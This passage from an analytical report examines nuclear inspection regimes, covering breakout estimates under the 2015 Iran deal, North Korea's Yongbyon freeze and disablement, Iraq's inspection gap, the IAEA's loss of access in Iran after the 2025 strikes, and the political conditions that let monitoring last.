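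The negotiators also tried to make a secret plant harder to supply and quicker to detect. The IAEA would monitor Iran's output of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and its rotors and bellows, which are essential centrifuge parts, for 20. To run a hidden plant, Iran would have had to divert both uranium and parts without the inspectors noticing, or obtain them secretly from abroad.

If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran had to let them in within 24 days, as Manchin's office noted. That delay could use up more than a quarter of a three-month breakout time, but it would matter much less if breakout took a year. It also gave Iran time to clean up. Uranium particles are difficult to remove completely, so the delay was less of a problem for finding enrichment than for finding computer work or tests of non-nuclear bomb parts.

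### From three months to a year

The American government estimated that before the deal Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and that the deal's caps would lengthen this to about a year.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. By Cochran's figures, producing a significant quantity of bomb-grade uranium takes about 5,400 units if a state starts with natural uranium, but only about 1,800 if it starts with uranium enriched to 4 per cent. Most of the work goes into the first few per cent. If an IR-1 does about one unit a year, which is a common rule of thumb, breakout takes this long:

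| | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 4 per cent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| About 19,000 centrifuges (before the deal) | 3½ months | 5 weeks |
| 5,060 centrifuges (under the deal) | 13 months | 4 months |

These sums ignore breakdowns and the time needed to rearrange the machines, but they are close to the official estimates. They also show why the deal capped the uranium stock as well as the centrifuges. Starting with about 620 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, 5,060 machines could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in four months. The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, which contains only about 200 kilograms of uranium. Using this stock first would have cut the thirteen months to a little over ten.

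Critics of the deal thought a year was too optimistic, and one of their main reasons was that Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges. Doubling the number of working machines halves the breakout time, and some of the stored machines were more powerful than the IR-1. But Iran would have had to break into stores that the IAEA was monitoring continuously and then spend time installing the machines, so governments would have had early warning.

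The estimate also depends on how much uranium a bomb needs. Cochran's organisation estimated that a state of medium technical ability would need nine kilograms for a 20-kiloton weapon. If that had been enough for Iran, its breakout time would have been less than five months instead of thirteen. The official estimate covered only the time needed to obtain the uranium, and Iran would still have had to build a working weapon. Including that work gives a longer warning time, but relying on the extra months is risky because inspectors have little chance of seeing uranium once it has left the plant for a secret workshop.

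A more basic criticism was that the one-year estimate applied only to a breakout at known sites. Iran might have preferred a slower, secret programme, and nobody could work out how long that would take from calculations based on Natanz. The deal addressed this risk through controls on ore and centrifuge parts, but whether they were good enough depended on whether Iran had uranium or parts that the IAEA had never counted.

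The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because the cap of 5,060 centrifuges lasted ten years and the limit on the uranium stock lasted fifteen. Breakout time would eventually have shortened even if Iran had obeyed every rule. Supporters hoped that Iran would have less reason to want a bomb by then, while opponents expected it to wait for the limits to expire. The United States withdrew in 2018, before either view could be tested.

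## Shutdowns that can be reversed and inspectors who lose access

Monitoring gives warning only while inspectors can get in. In North Korea, Iraq and Iran, inspectors had to leave sites they had been monitoring and knew well. North Korea restarted equipment it had only switched off. Iraq went back to building banned missiles, and other governments assumed it had done far worse. In Iran, inspectors have been unable to check a large stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025.

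### Why coming back doesn't close a gap

Suppose inspectors seal 100 containers of enriched uranium and then have to leave for a year. When they return, the seals are broken, but the inspectors can still weigh and sample the contents. If all the uranium is there, they have regained most of the knowledge they lost. If ten containers are missing and the owner says a fire destroyed them, the inspectors have to find the residue or take the owner's word for it.

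A factory that makes centrifuge parts is a harder case, because it can keep working while the inspectors are away. If they return to find 5,000 rotors in the store, they can't tell from the count whether the owner made exactly 5,000 or made 8,000 and moved 3,000 to a hidden plant.

The IAEA has both problems in Iran. It cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran has made, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency describes its more recent loss of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium as a problem to address urgently, which suggests it still hopes to recover much of that knowledge.

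To rebuild a baseline, inspectors start from the last figures they verified and ask the owner to declare everything that has happened since. They compare the declaration with evidence that is hard to fake consistently, such as purchase records, electricity use, waste and raw materials. The comparison usually gives a range instead of a single figure, and it depends on the evidence surviving.

North Korea destroyed evidence of this kind in 1994. In 1992 it had told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times, so the total was probably higher. The fuel rods in North Korea's reactor could have helped to settle the question. If they had been there since the reactor started in 1986, North Korea could not have taken plutonium from an earlier full load. The IAEA wanted to set aside selected rods, record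 their positions and measure how long each had been in use.

In May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without allowing this, and mixed them up. IAEA inspectors were still on site and could see the rods, but the agency told the United Nations that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

### The freeze at Yongbyon

That October, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme, and in return an American-led group would supply fuel oil and build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

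The freeze covered five facilities, most of them at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. Three were usable: a small reactor that could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, a plant for making its fuel, and a reprocessing plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. The other two were larger, unfinished reactors.

IAEA inspectors monitored the shutdown by sealing equipment, installing cameras, and living near the site so they could visit often. American and North Korean workers packed the 8,000 used rods into about 400 steel canisters, which went back into the storage pond under IAEA seal. The rods held roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs.

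The inspectors could confirm that the reactor was off and that the canisters had not moved. They were less able to determine what North Korea had done before the shutdown, because it would not let them measure the plutonium in the rods or study the waste at the reprocessing plant. The Agreed Framework also postponed a full investigation until much of the first power reactor was complete.

The freeze held for eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the fuel oil shipments stopped. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its facilities. It began breaking seals and disabling cameras on 21 December, and the last inspectors left ten days later.

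Detection was almost immediate, because North Korea had announced what it was going to do and the IAEA watched it break the seals. But governments had no response ready that would stop North Korea. The reactor was running again by the end of February 2003. North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of June. In January 2004 it showed the storage pond to American visitors, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. They found that the canisters were gone. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

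### Disablement in 2007 and 2008

In July 2007 North Korea shut Yongbyon down again and let the IAEA back in. In October it agreed to disable the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant, which was meant to be harder to reverse than a shutdown. American experts arrived in November to oversee the work.

Workers removed furnaces and lathes from the fuel plant. At the reprocessing plant they cut steam lines and removed the drives from machines that handled incoming fuel. At the reactor they disconnected the cooling system, stripped the inside of the cooling tower and began unloading the fuel. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the tower in front of television cameras.

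Most of this was real damage, but the removed equipment and the fuel stayed in storage at Yongbyon. Unloading the reactor made it harder to restart, since North Korea would need thousands of new fuel rods, but it also moved the old rods closer to the reprocessing plant. By April 2009 workers had taken out about 6,500 of the old rods.

North Korea stopped the work in August 2008 during a dispute over whether the United States would take it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it had the IAEA remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. It resumed disablement in October, after the United States took it off the list. North Korea ended all cooperation on 14 April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and the inspectors left two days later.

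| | Freeze, ended December 2002 | Disablement, ended April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor running again | About 2 months after inspectors left | More than 4 years after inspectors left |
| Used fuel reprocessed, by North Korea's account | About 6 months after inspectors left | About 4½ months after inspectors left |

Disablement did little to stop North Korea from quickly extracting plutonium from fuel it already had. North Korea said it was reprocessing again by 25 April 2009, nine days after the inspectors left. It may have started repairing the plant the previous September, but even in that case the restart would have taken only about seven months.

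The figure for the reactor probably overstates how well disablement worked. North Korea did not announce a restart until April 2013, and satellite images indicated that the reactor was running by about September. That suggests that the remaining repairs took around five months and that North Korea had not been in a hurry. It cooled the reactor with river water instead of rebuilding the cooling tower.

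Meanwhile, North Korea had switched to enriching uranium as its route to a bomb. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a hall at the fuel plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors had been in that part of the site until April 2009, so North Korea had turned a disabled building into an enrichment plant in about nineteen months, probably using centrifuges it had already made or tested elsewhere.

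### What dismantling in 1994 would have changed

If North Korea had sent the 8,000 fuel rods abroad in 1994 and demolished the reprocessing plant, it could not have separated their plutonium in 2003. It had spent about seven years building the reactor and several years on the reprocessing plant. Rebuilding both in secret would have been difficult, because reactors give off heat and reprocessing plants release detectable gases.

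That would probably have delayed the North Korean arsenal by years. It might not have prevented a first test, because American intelligence agencies thought North Korea could have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before 1992. It would also not have stopped uranium enrichment, which North Korea was pursuing elsewhere with equipment and designs from Pakistan.

North Korea had agreed to dismantle the frozen facilities, but only as the promised new power reactors were completed. Until then, it was keeping the plants as security for that promise. If the United States had insisted on demolition first, it might have got neither demolition nor a freeze.

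The freeze also did lasting damage to the two unfinished reactors, which deteriorated while construction was halted. North Korea never finished them. According to a 2002 American intelligence estimate, they could together have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. Eight years of monitored shutdown set them back more than disablement later set back the working reactor because, unlike sealed fuel, an abandoned building site decays over time.

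The fuel was therefore the most useful thing to remove in 1994. It could be moved in a few hundred canisters, and North Korea's quickest route to several bombs depended on it. The Agreed Framework provided for shipping it out, but only once suppliers began delivering the main nuclear components for the first power reactor, which never happened.

### Iraq without inspectors, 1998 to 2002

Iraq had less to restart than North Korea, because UNSCOM had already destroyed so much. Iraq stopped cooperating with monitoring at the end of October 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq did not let the inspectors return. For nearly four years, the only international nuclear inspections in Iraq were short annual visits by the IAEA to check a declared store of uranium.

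Iraq used some of this time to work on missiles. The most important was the Al Samoud 2, which burned liquid fuel and used engines from an anti-aircraft missile. It was 760 millimetres wide, although UNSCOM had told Iraq in 1994 to keep its missiles under 600. In 1997 UNSCOM had also told Iraq not to use engines of this kind in ballistic missiles. Iraq had imported 380 suitable engines in breach of the embargo.

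Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under UNMOVIC and the IAEA. That December, Iraq declared test flights of up to 183 kilometres, 33 more than the limit. It argued that the finished missile would be heavier than the test versions and would not fly as far. UNMOVIC asked a panel of outside missile experts to check the calculations. The panel concluded in February 2003 that the missile could fly more than 150 kilometres, and UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, ordered Iraq to destroy it.

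Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March and had destroyed 72 under the inspectors' supervision, well over half its stock, by the time they left on 18 March. The old written limits on width, engines and range helped a great deal, because they let UNMOVIC show a violation with a tape measure and flight data even though nobody had watched Iraq develop the missile.

The gap had therefore let Iraq break its obligations, but within a few months inspectors had found the main violation and were removing it. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had also been designing missiles with ranges of several hundred kilometres, though Iraq had not produced any.

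### How missing records became evidence of weapons

UNMOVIC could not resolve the older questions in the same way. UNSCOM had left a long list of weapons and ingredients that Iraq had made or bought but could not prove it had destroyed. Inspectors subtracted known use and destruction and called the remainder "unaccounted for", as in the plutonium accounts at Rokkasho.

A remainder like this can mean that Iraq was hiding weapons, that it had destroyed them without keeping records, or that the original figures were wrong. In February 2003, Blix cited to the Security Council the example of 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that were unaccounted for. He warned that "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule it out.

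The American and British governments were much less cautious. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They admitted they had little specific information about the chemical stockpile but said it was probably at least 100 tonnes. In February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that UNSCOM thought Iraq could have made 25,000 litres of anthrax, and that Iraq had not accounted for even a teaspoonful.

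Analysts had good reasons for suspicion. Iraq had hidden the purpose of Al Hakam for four years and had concealed missiles, documents and whole programmes, so it could easily be lying again. The loss of inspectors in 1998 also deprived analysts of the best source of evidence that might have changed their minds.

But the missing records added little to the case that Iraq still had hidden weapons. Its accounts would have had much the same gap whether it had secretly kept the weapons or, as it claimed, secretly destroyed them in 1991. Iraq's history of lying did make hidden weapons more plausible.

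The new inspections deserved more weight than they got. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited. It found the missiles and a small number of empty chemical warheads, but no active chemical or biological programme. The IAEA reported in March that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years, but the invasion began on 20 March.

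The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. It recovered some chemical munitions from before 1991 but concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. It also learned that Iraqi scientists had never disclosed where they dumped some of the anthrax because the site was within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and they were afraid to admit this to their own government.

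Inspectors in 2003 could find out fairly quickly what Iraq was doing then, but no amount of access could have recreated the records Iraq failed to keep in 1991. Iraq may therefore have been unable to give the complete account of the past that some governments demanded.

The war then destroyed part of the baseline that UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had built. Looters stripped many monitored sites, and in 2004 UNMOVIC traced engines of the type used in the Al Samoud 2 to scrapyards in Jordan and Rotterdam.

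### Iran's monitoring shrinks, 2018 to 2025

The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon the deal's limits in steps, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out its commitments altogether. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to information and places.

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required it. They lost access to the workshops that made and tested centrifuges. Cameras went on recording there for a time, but Iran kept the recordings.

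Inspectors' knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme eroded gradually at first. In late 2021 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its board that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge "had recently significantly further declined", according to the International Crisis Group. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) warned that inspectors were less able to detect Iran moving equipment or material to undeclared sites. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal, which made the loss of knowledge permanent.

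By June 2025 the IAEA knew a lot about what was happening inside Iran's enrichment plants but very little about where new centrifuges went. It counted 125 full-sized cascades at three plants, with more than 20,000 centrifuges in total. Inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, but they had not checked centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021.

### The strikes of June 2025

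On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June but cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. A year later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

Also on 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

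The attacks destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). They also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts. The IAEA based these assessments mainly on satellite images because it could not visit the sites.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on the day the bombing started. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the IAEA estimated the rest from Iran's information and the plants' past operation. The starting figure is therefore good, but the IAEA doesn't know how much of the uranium survived or where it is.

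The material is easy to move. It would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across, according to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) by Tariq Rauf, who used to head the IAEA's work on verification policy. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 20 per cent and more than eight tonnes enriched to lower levels.

Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, takes little further work. By a standard calculation, producing one IAEA significant quantity takes about 60 separative work units from 60 per cent material if the waste is left at 20 per cent, compared with about 5,400 from natural uranium. Some 250 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could supply those 60 units in three months. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges at its declared plants, and nobody outside the country can say how many it had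 made for use elsewhere.

### What bombing does that a freeze does not

The freeze at Yongbyon preserved North Korea's equipment and the inspectors' knowledge of it. When North Korea ended the freeze, it got back a working reactor and fuel ready for reprocessing. But other governments knew when it had resumed work, which facilities it was using and roughly how much plutonium it could extract.

After the bombing, Iran can't simply switch Natanz back on the way North Korea restarted its reactor. But the IAEA can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in, or whether enrichment has stopped. Before the attacks, inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

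As with Osirak, whether this was a good exchange depends on whether Iran had already decided to build a bomb, which the inspection record doesn't show. But the attacks also removed the inspectors, who were the people most likely to notice if Iran moved closer to building one.

The IAEA lost knowledge because of Iran's decisions as well as the bombing. Iran had shut the agency out of its centrifuge workshops four years earlier, and it refused access to the damaged sites once the fighting stopped. But an attack makes such a refusal much more likely, and it destroys the seals, records and undisturbed containers that inspectors would need even if they were allowed in.

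Supervised dismantling avoids much of this problem. At Al Hakam, UNSCOM listed the equipment before the demolition, watched it happen and could return afterwards. Inspectors in Iran have had to judge the destruction from satellite images, which can show a hole in a roof but not whether anyone had emptied the room below beforehand.

### Eighteen months outside

Iran at first allowed inspectors some access. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors then visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the Tehran research reactor and three other undamaged sites in the capital, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. They did not get into any of the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in November, after European governments brought back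 UN sanctions and the IAEA's board demanded more information.

In early February 2026, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused on the grounds that they had been attacked. The vehicles may have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or protecting the entrance from another strike, and satellite images alone could not show which.

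The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Their strikes damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak before the main fighting wound down in April. When inspectors returned to Iran at the beginning of June, they could visit only Bushehr, the site of least concern.

For a few weeks that summer, an agreement seemed possible. On 17 June Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding outlining a final deal. It had 14 points and gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate that deal, according to KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). They agreed that, at a minimum, Iran's enriched uranium would be "down-blended" on site under IAEA supervision, or mixed with less enriched uranium until it was no longer close to weapons grade.

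The two sides disagreed within days about what this meant. Trump insisted that Iran had fully accepted inspections. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that access to damaged sites and nuclear material would come only as part of a final agreement, after practical steps to lift sanctions. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the IAEA's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

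Iran then allowed no inspections at all, even at Bushehr, in the period before the board's September meeting, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month and in October but did not get access to any other sites.

In his report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. The IAEA normally checks highly enriched uranium every 30 days, according to Iran International, but it had not checked the stock enriched to 60 per cent for 17 months. Five days after the report, Grossi told reporters, "We cannot say where it is" (reported in Arabic in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, 2026).

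This is a statement about what the IAEA knows, and it doesn't show that Iran has moved uranium to a weapons programme. Iraq is a reason not to treat gaps in inspectors' knowledge as proof of diversion. The comparison is limited, though, because Iraq's missing weapons were partly the product of uncertain estimates, while inspectors had, shortly before the attacks, verified nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That uranium still exists unless the bombing scattered it.

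### What a new baseline in Iran would take

Iran would first have to file a special report on the location and condition of its nuclear material and the damaged facilities. Its safeguards agreement already requires this report, but Iran has not filed it. Inspectors would then have to enter sites that may contain unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. Rauf suggests having IAEA safety and inspection teams help Iran recover the material, sort it by enrichment level and catalogue it.

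Inspectors would have IAEA records from late May and early June 2025 for comparison. Rauf points out that these include an accurate count of tagged cylinders at each enrichment level. If Iran presented intact all the cylinders of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, inspectors could fairly quickly recover most of what they knew about that part of the stock.

Accounting for the stock would be much harder if some cylinders had burst. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to about 42 kilograms of this material. If inspectors accounted for nine tenths of the stock and Iran said the rest was mixed into rubble, about 44 kilograms would remain in doubt, which is enough for a bomb.

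Down-blending would make the material Iran handed over much less dangerous, but it would not show whether Iran had kept any back. It also would not help inspectors account for centrifuges. They could try to estimate how many Iran has made since 2021 from workshop records and purchases of materials, but the strikes hit several of the workshops, and the estimate might be wrong by hundreds of machines. An error that large would matter much less if all the highly enriched uranium were accounted for, because a small hidden plant would need a long time to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb.

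Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small technical steps, without waiting for a wider political agreement. Iran has rejected that sequence. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that until the IAEA condemned the attacks, it could not demand inspections of attacked or threatened sites to maintain continuity of knowledge, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

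An Iranian deputy foreign minister had earlier claimed that inspections of the damaged plants were probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked. Iran has obvious reasons to make that accusation, and the accusation does not release it from its safeguards agreement. But the fear behind it has some basis, because an accurate inventory would give the IAEA a list of the surviving centrifuges and cylinders and their locations, which a government planning another attack would also want.

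## Political conditions under which monitoring lasts

North Korea, Iraq and Iran all let inspectors work for years and then shut them out, even though the cameras and seals were working. Former inspectors and scholars have suggested five political conditions for keeping inspectors in: the enforcing powers stay united, the inspected state gains from complying, the inspectors don't spy for anyone, funding and attention last for decades, and nobody attacks the declared sites. Good evidence supports each condition, but each also has at least one case that fits it poorly.

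### United powers

UNMOVIC put cohesion among the five permanent members of the Security Council first in its list of lessons, because an inspected state would probably exploit any split. Iraq tried to exploit such splits. From 1996 the UN let it sell oil to buy food and other civilian goods, and Iraq could choose its trading partners. By 2002 Russia had signed deals worth more than $4 billion and also hoped to recover about $8 billion in Soviet-era loans, according to *Disarming Iraq* (Phillips, 2002), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

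After inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the Security Council took about a year to agree on a replacement for UNSCOM, and three permanent members abstained in the vote. Joseph Cirincione describes these divisions in his paper in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq: A New Approach* (2002). The Council grew more united in 2002, partly because its other members wanted to stop the United States from acting alone, and inspectors returned to Iraq that November.

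In April 2009 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed to condemn North Korea's rocket launch, and North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors. Under the arrangement that covered Votkinsk, two rivals monitored each other's factories for thirteen years without a united group of powers to enforce it. Each could retaliate by shutting out the other's inspectors. Unity among the major powers seems to matter most when outsiders impose monitoring on a state that doesn't want it.

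### A reward the state believes in

The Security Council originally promised to lift the embargo on Iraqi goods once Iraq had disarmed. When it created UNMOVIC in 1999, the Council offered only to suspend sanctions, which Ritter thought weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate. A 1998 American law had also made removing Saddam Hussein official policy, so Iraq could reasonably doubt that complying would bring it any benefit.

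Phillips drew the opposite conclusion from Iraq's behaviour. Iraq had given up more than $120 billion in oil income rather than comply, which he took as a measure of how much Saddam valued his weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles, so Iraq was not forgoing the income to protect a hidden arsenal. Still, a very large reward did not secure its full cooperation. Iraq may not have believed the offer, or it may have feared that inspections would make it lose something more valuable than oil.

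UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. Those inspections went ahead without incident. However, both governments had already decided to give up their weapons, so they needed less of a reward to cooperate.

After the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, Iran continued to let inspectors into its centrifuge workshops until February 2021. It may have been hoping for European help or a new American president. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, still cites 16 consecutive agency reports confirming that Iran had kept its side of the deal, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026) by Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. Any new offer to Iran will have to overcome its experience of losing sanctions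 relief while it was complying.

### UNSCOM and the spies

UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own. Ekeus wrote in the Carnegie Endowment collection that more than thirty governments gave it information, although fewer than five did so regularly. He considered this help indispensable, but intelligence agencies wanted to know whether their information had proved useful, so UNSCOM had to tell them something about its inspections in return. Governments also lent UNSCOM almost all its headquarters staff and paid their salaries.

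In 1996 UNSCOM began intercepting communications inside Iraq to find out whether Iraqi officials were moving banned equipment to hide it from inspectors. It needed foreign governments to help run the system, which gave them a chance to collect unrelated intelligence. Ekeus admitted that there had been "some clumsy efforts in that direction", which he said hurt UNSCOM's credibility and produced nothing of value for those who made them.

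Other accounts describe more serious misuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), citing research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, says that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Ritter, a critic of American policy who resigned from UNSCOM in protest in 1998, reports that the planners of that December's bombing made extensive use of UNSCOM's information when they chose palaces and security buildings as targets. Ekeus had reason to defend UNSCOM, so his admission is strong evidence that somebody misused the inspections, but the extent of the misuse is less certain.

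Cirincione thought UNSCOM lost the Council's support and ended sooner because of the espionage reports. UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors must be completely independent and be seen as independent, so its own staff worked on UN contracts.

Phillips expected this independence to make UNMOVIC weaker, because it would lose direct access to governments' intelligence. Inspectors did need help to surprise Iraq. A panel of former inspectors judged that only half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had really surprised it. Iraq was also spying on UNSCOM. When Hussein Kamel met Ekeus after defecting, he recognised UNSCOM's interpreter as an agent he himself had planted.

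UNMOVIC found Iraq's main missile violation within three months. Despite its independence, it had to leave when the United States decided to invade. UNSCOM had ties to intelligence agencies but kept inspectors in Iraq for more than seven years. Spying probably damaged UNSCOM gradually, by giving Iraq a complaint that other governments found believable.

### Decades of money and attention

Ritter thought that monitoring in Iraq would have to continue indefinitely, but the Security Council had set up UNSCOM for a job that many expected to take a year. Until 1996, UNSCOM depended on frozen Iraqi assets and contributions from governments for its funding.

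The enforcing governments also became less attentive. After the 1998 bombing, the Clinton administration quietly disengaged from Iraq, according to Cirincione. Two years later the UN's sanctions committee failed to stop Iraq from restoring international flights. Patrick Clawson, another contributor to the Carnegie collection, observed that Saddam could endure sanctions longer than other governments could maintain them. Monitoring has a similar problem, because the inspected government may care intensely about it while the enforcing governments have many other concerns.

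Monitoring can last without intense attention. The IAEA has inspected Japan for decades with little public interest, using permanent staff and a regular budget that its member states fund. Attention also doesn't always help. Governments followed the inspections in Iraq closely in early 2003, and two of those governments ended them by going to war. A dependable budget probably helps routine inspections more than periods of high-level interest do, although somebody still has to notice when inspectors report a violation.

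### Monitoring under threat of attack

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening to attack Iran's nuclear facilities again (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Monitoring cannot proceed while under threat, Iran tells UN nuclear agency*). Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

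Najafi told the agency's board that Iran would not accept attacks and demands for detailed disclosure at the same time. He questioned whether attackers could use inspectors' findings to plan new strikes, and said Iran would judge each inspection request separately. He also claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations, but said it had not yet done so.

The IAEA accepts part of this argument. Grossi has said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the agency's statute, according to Tabnak. The agency also acknowledges that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). But Grossi maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In November 2025 he also rejected the idea that bombed sites need special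 inspection rules. If a country reports that something has been destroyed, he said, "we must see it" (Swissinfo's *El OIEA insiste en pedir acceso a las instalaciones nucleares atacadas*, in Spanish).

Grossi's legal position doesn't make Iran's fear unreasonable, but the fear explains only some of Iran's refusals. Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors four years before the strikes of June 2025. TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reported that Iran let inspectors return to undamaged facilities after the strikes, so an attack doesn't rule out every inspection.

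The threat of an attack helped bring inspectors back to Iraq. Iraq had flatly rejected UNMOVIC in 2001, and Cirincione credits American threats with changing its position. UNMOVIC also thought that inspections needed military pressure behind them. But the inspected state must be able to avoid the attack by cooperating. Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2002 that the United States should threaten to overthrow Saddam if he obstructed inspections, but promise not to attack while they were working. Without that promise, she wrote, Iraq would have no reason to comply.

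A government asked to admit inspectors in future has two recent reasons to doubt that doing so will protect it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 while Iraq was still destroying its missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision, and Israel bombed Iran three days after inspectors had visited Fordow. Iran was not in full compliance, though, and the IAEA's board had declared the day before the attack that it was violating its safeguards agreement.

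### When inspection reveals too much

Iran's fear that an inventory could become a target list is an example of a wider problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains why states make so few arms control agreements, even though arming is expensive for everyone. They point out that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, does not explain why states refuse to let inspectors see enough to remove that fear.

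In their model, one state is tempted to arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by using the information to attack, or to win an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe later built a similar idea into their concept of integration.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 1 unit and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding this year. Success would leave the state 60 units better off than if the agreement collapsed, so the expected profit is 6 − 1 = 5. If keeping the agreement is worth 10 units more than its collapse, cheating stops paying once the chance of exposure reaches one half. A successful attempt exposes itself, because the new weapon becomes obvious. Monitoring therefore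 has to catch about 44 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5

If inspections good enough to catch more than 30 per cent would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection satisfies both states. If the limit is 70 per cent instead, they can choose any level between 44 and 70. If inspectors reveal nothing except whether the state is complying, the model predicts that the two states can always agree, however tempting it is to cheat.

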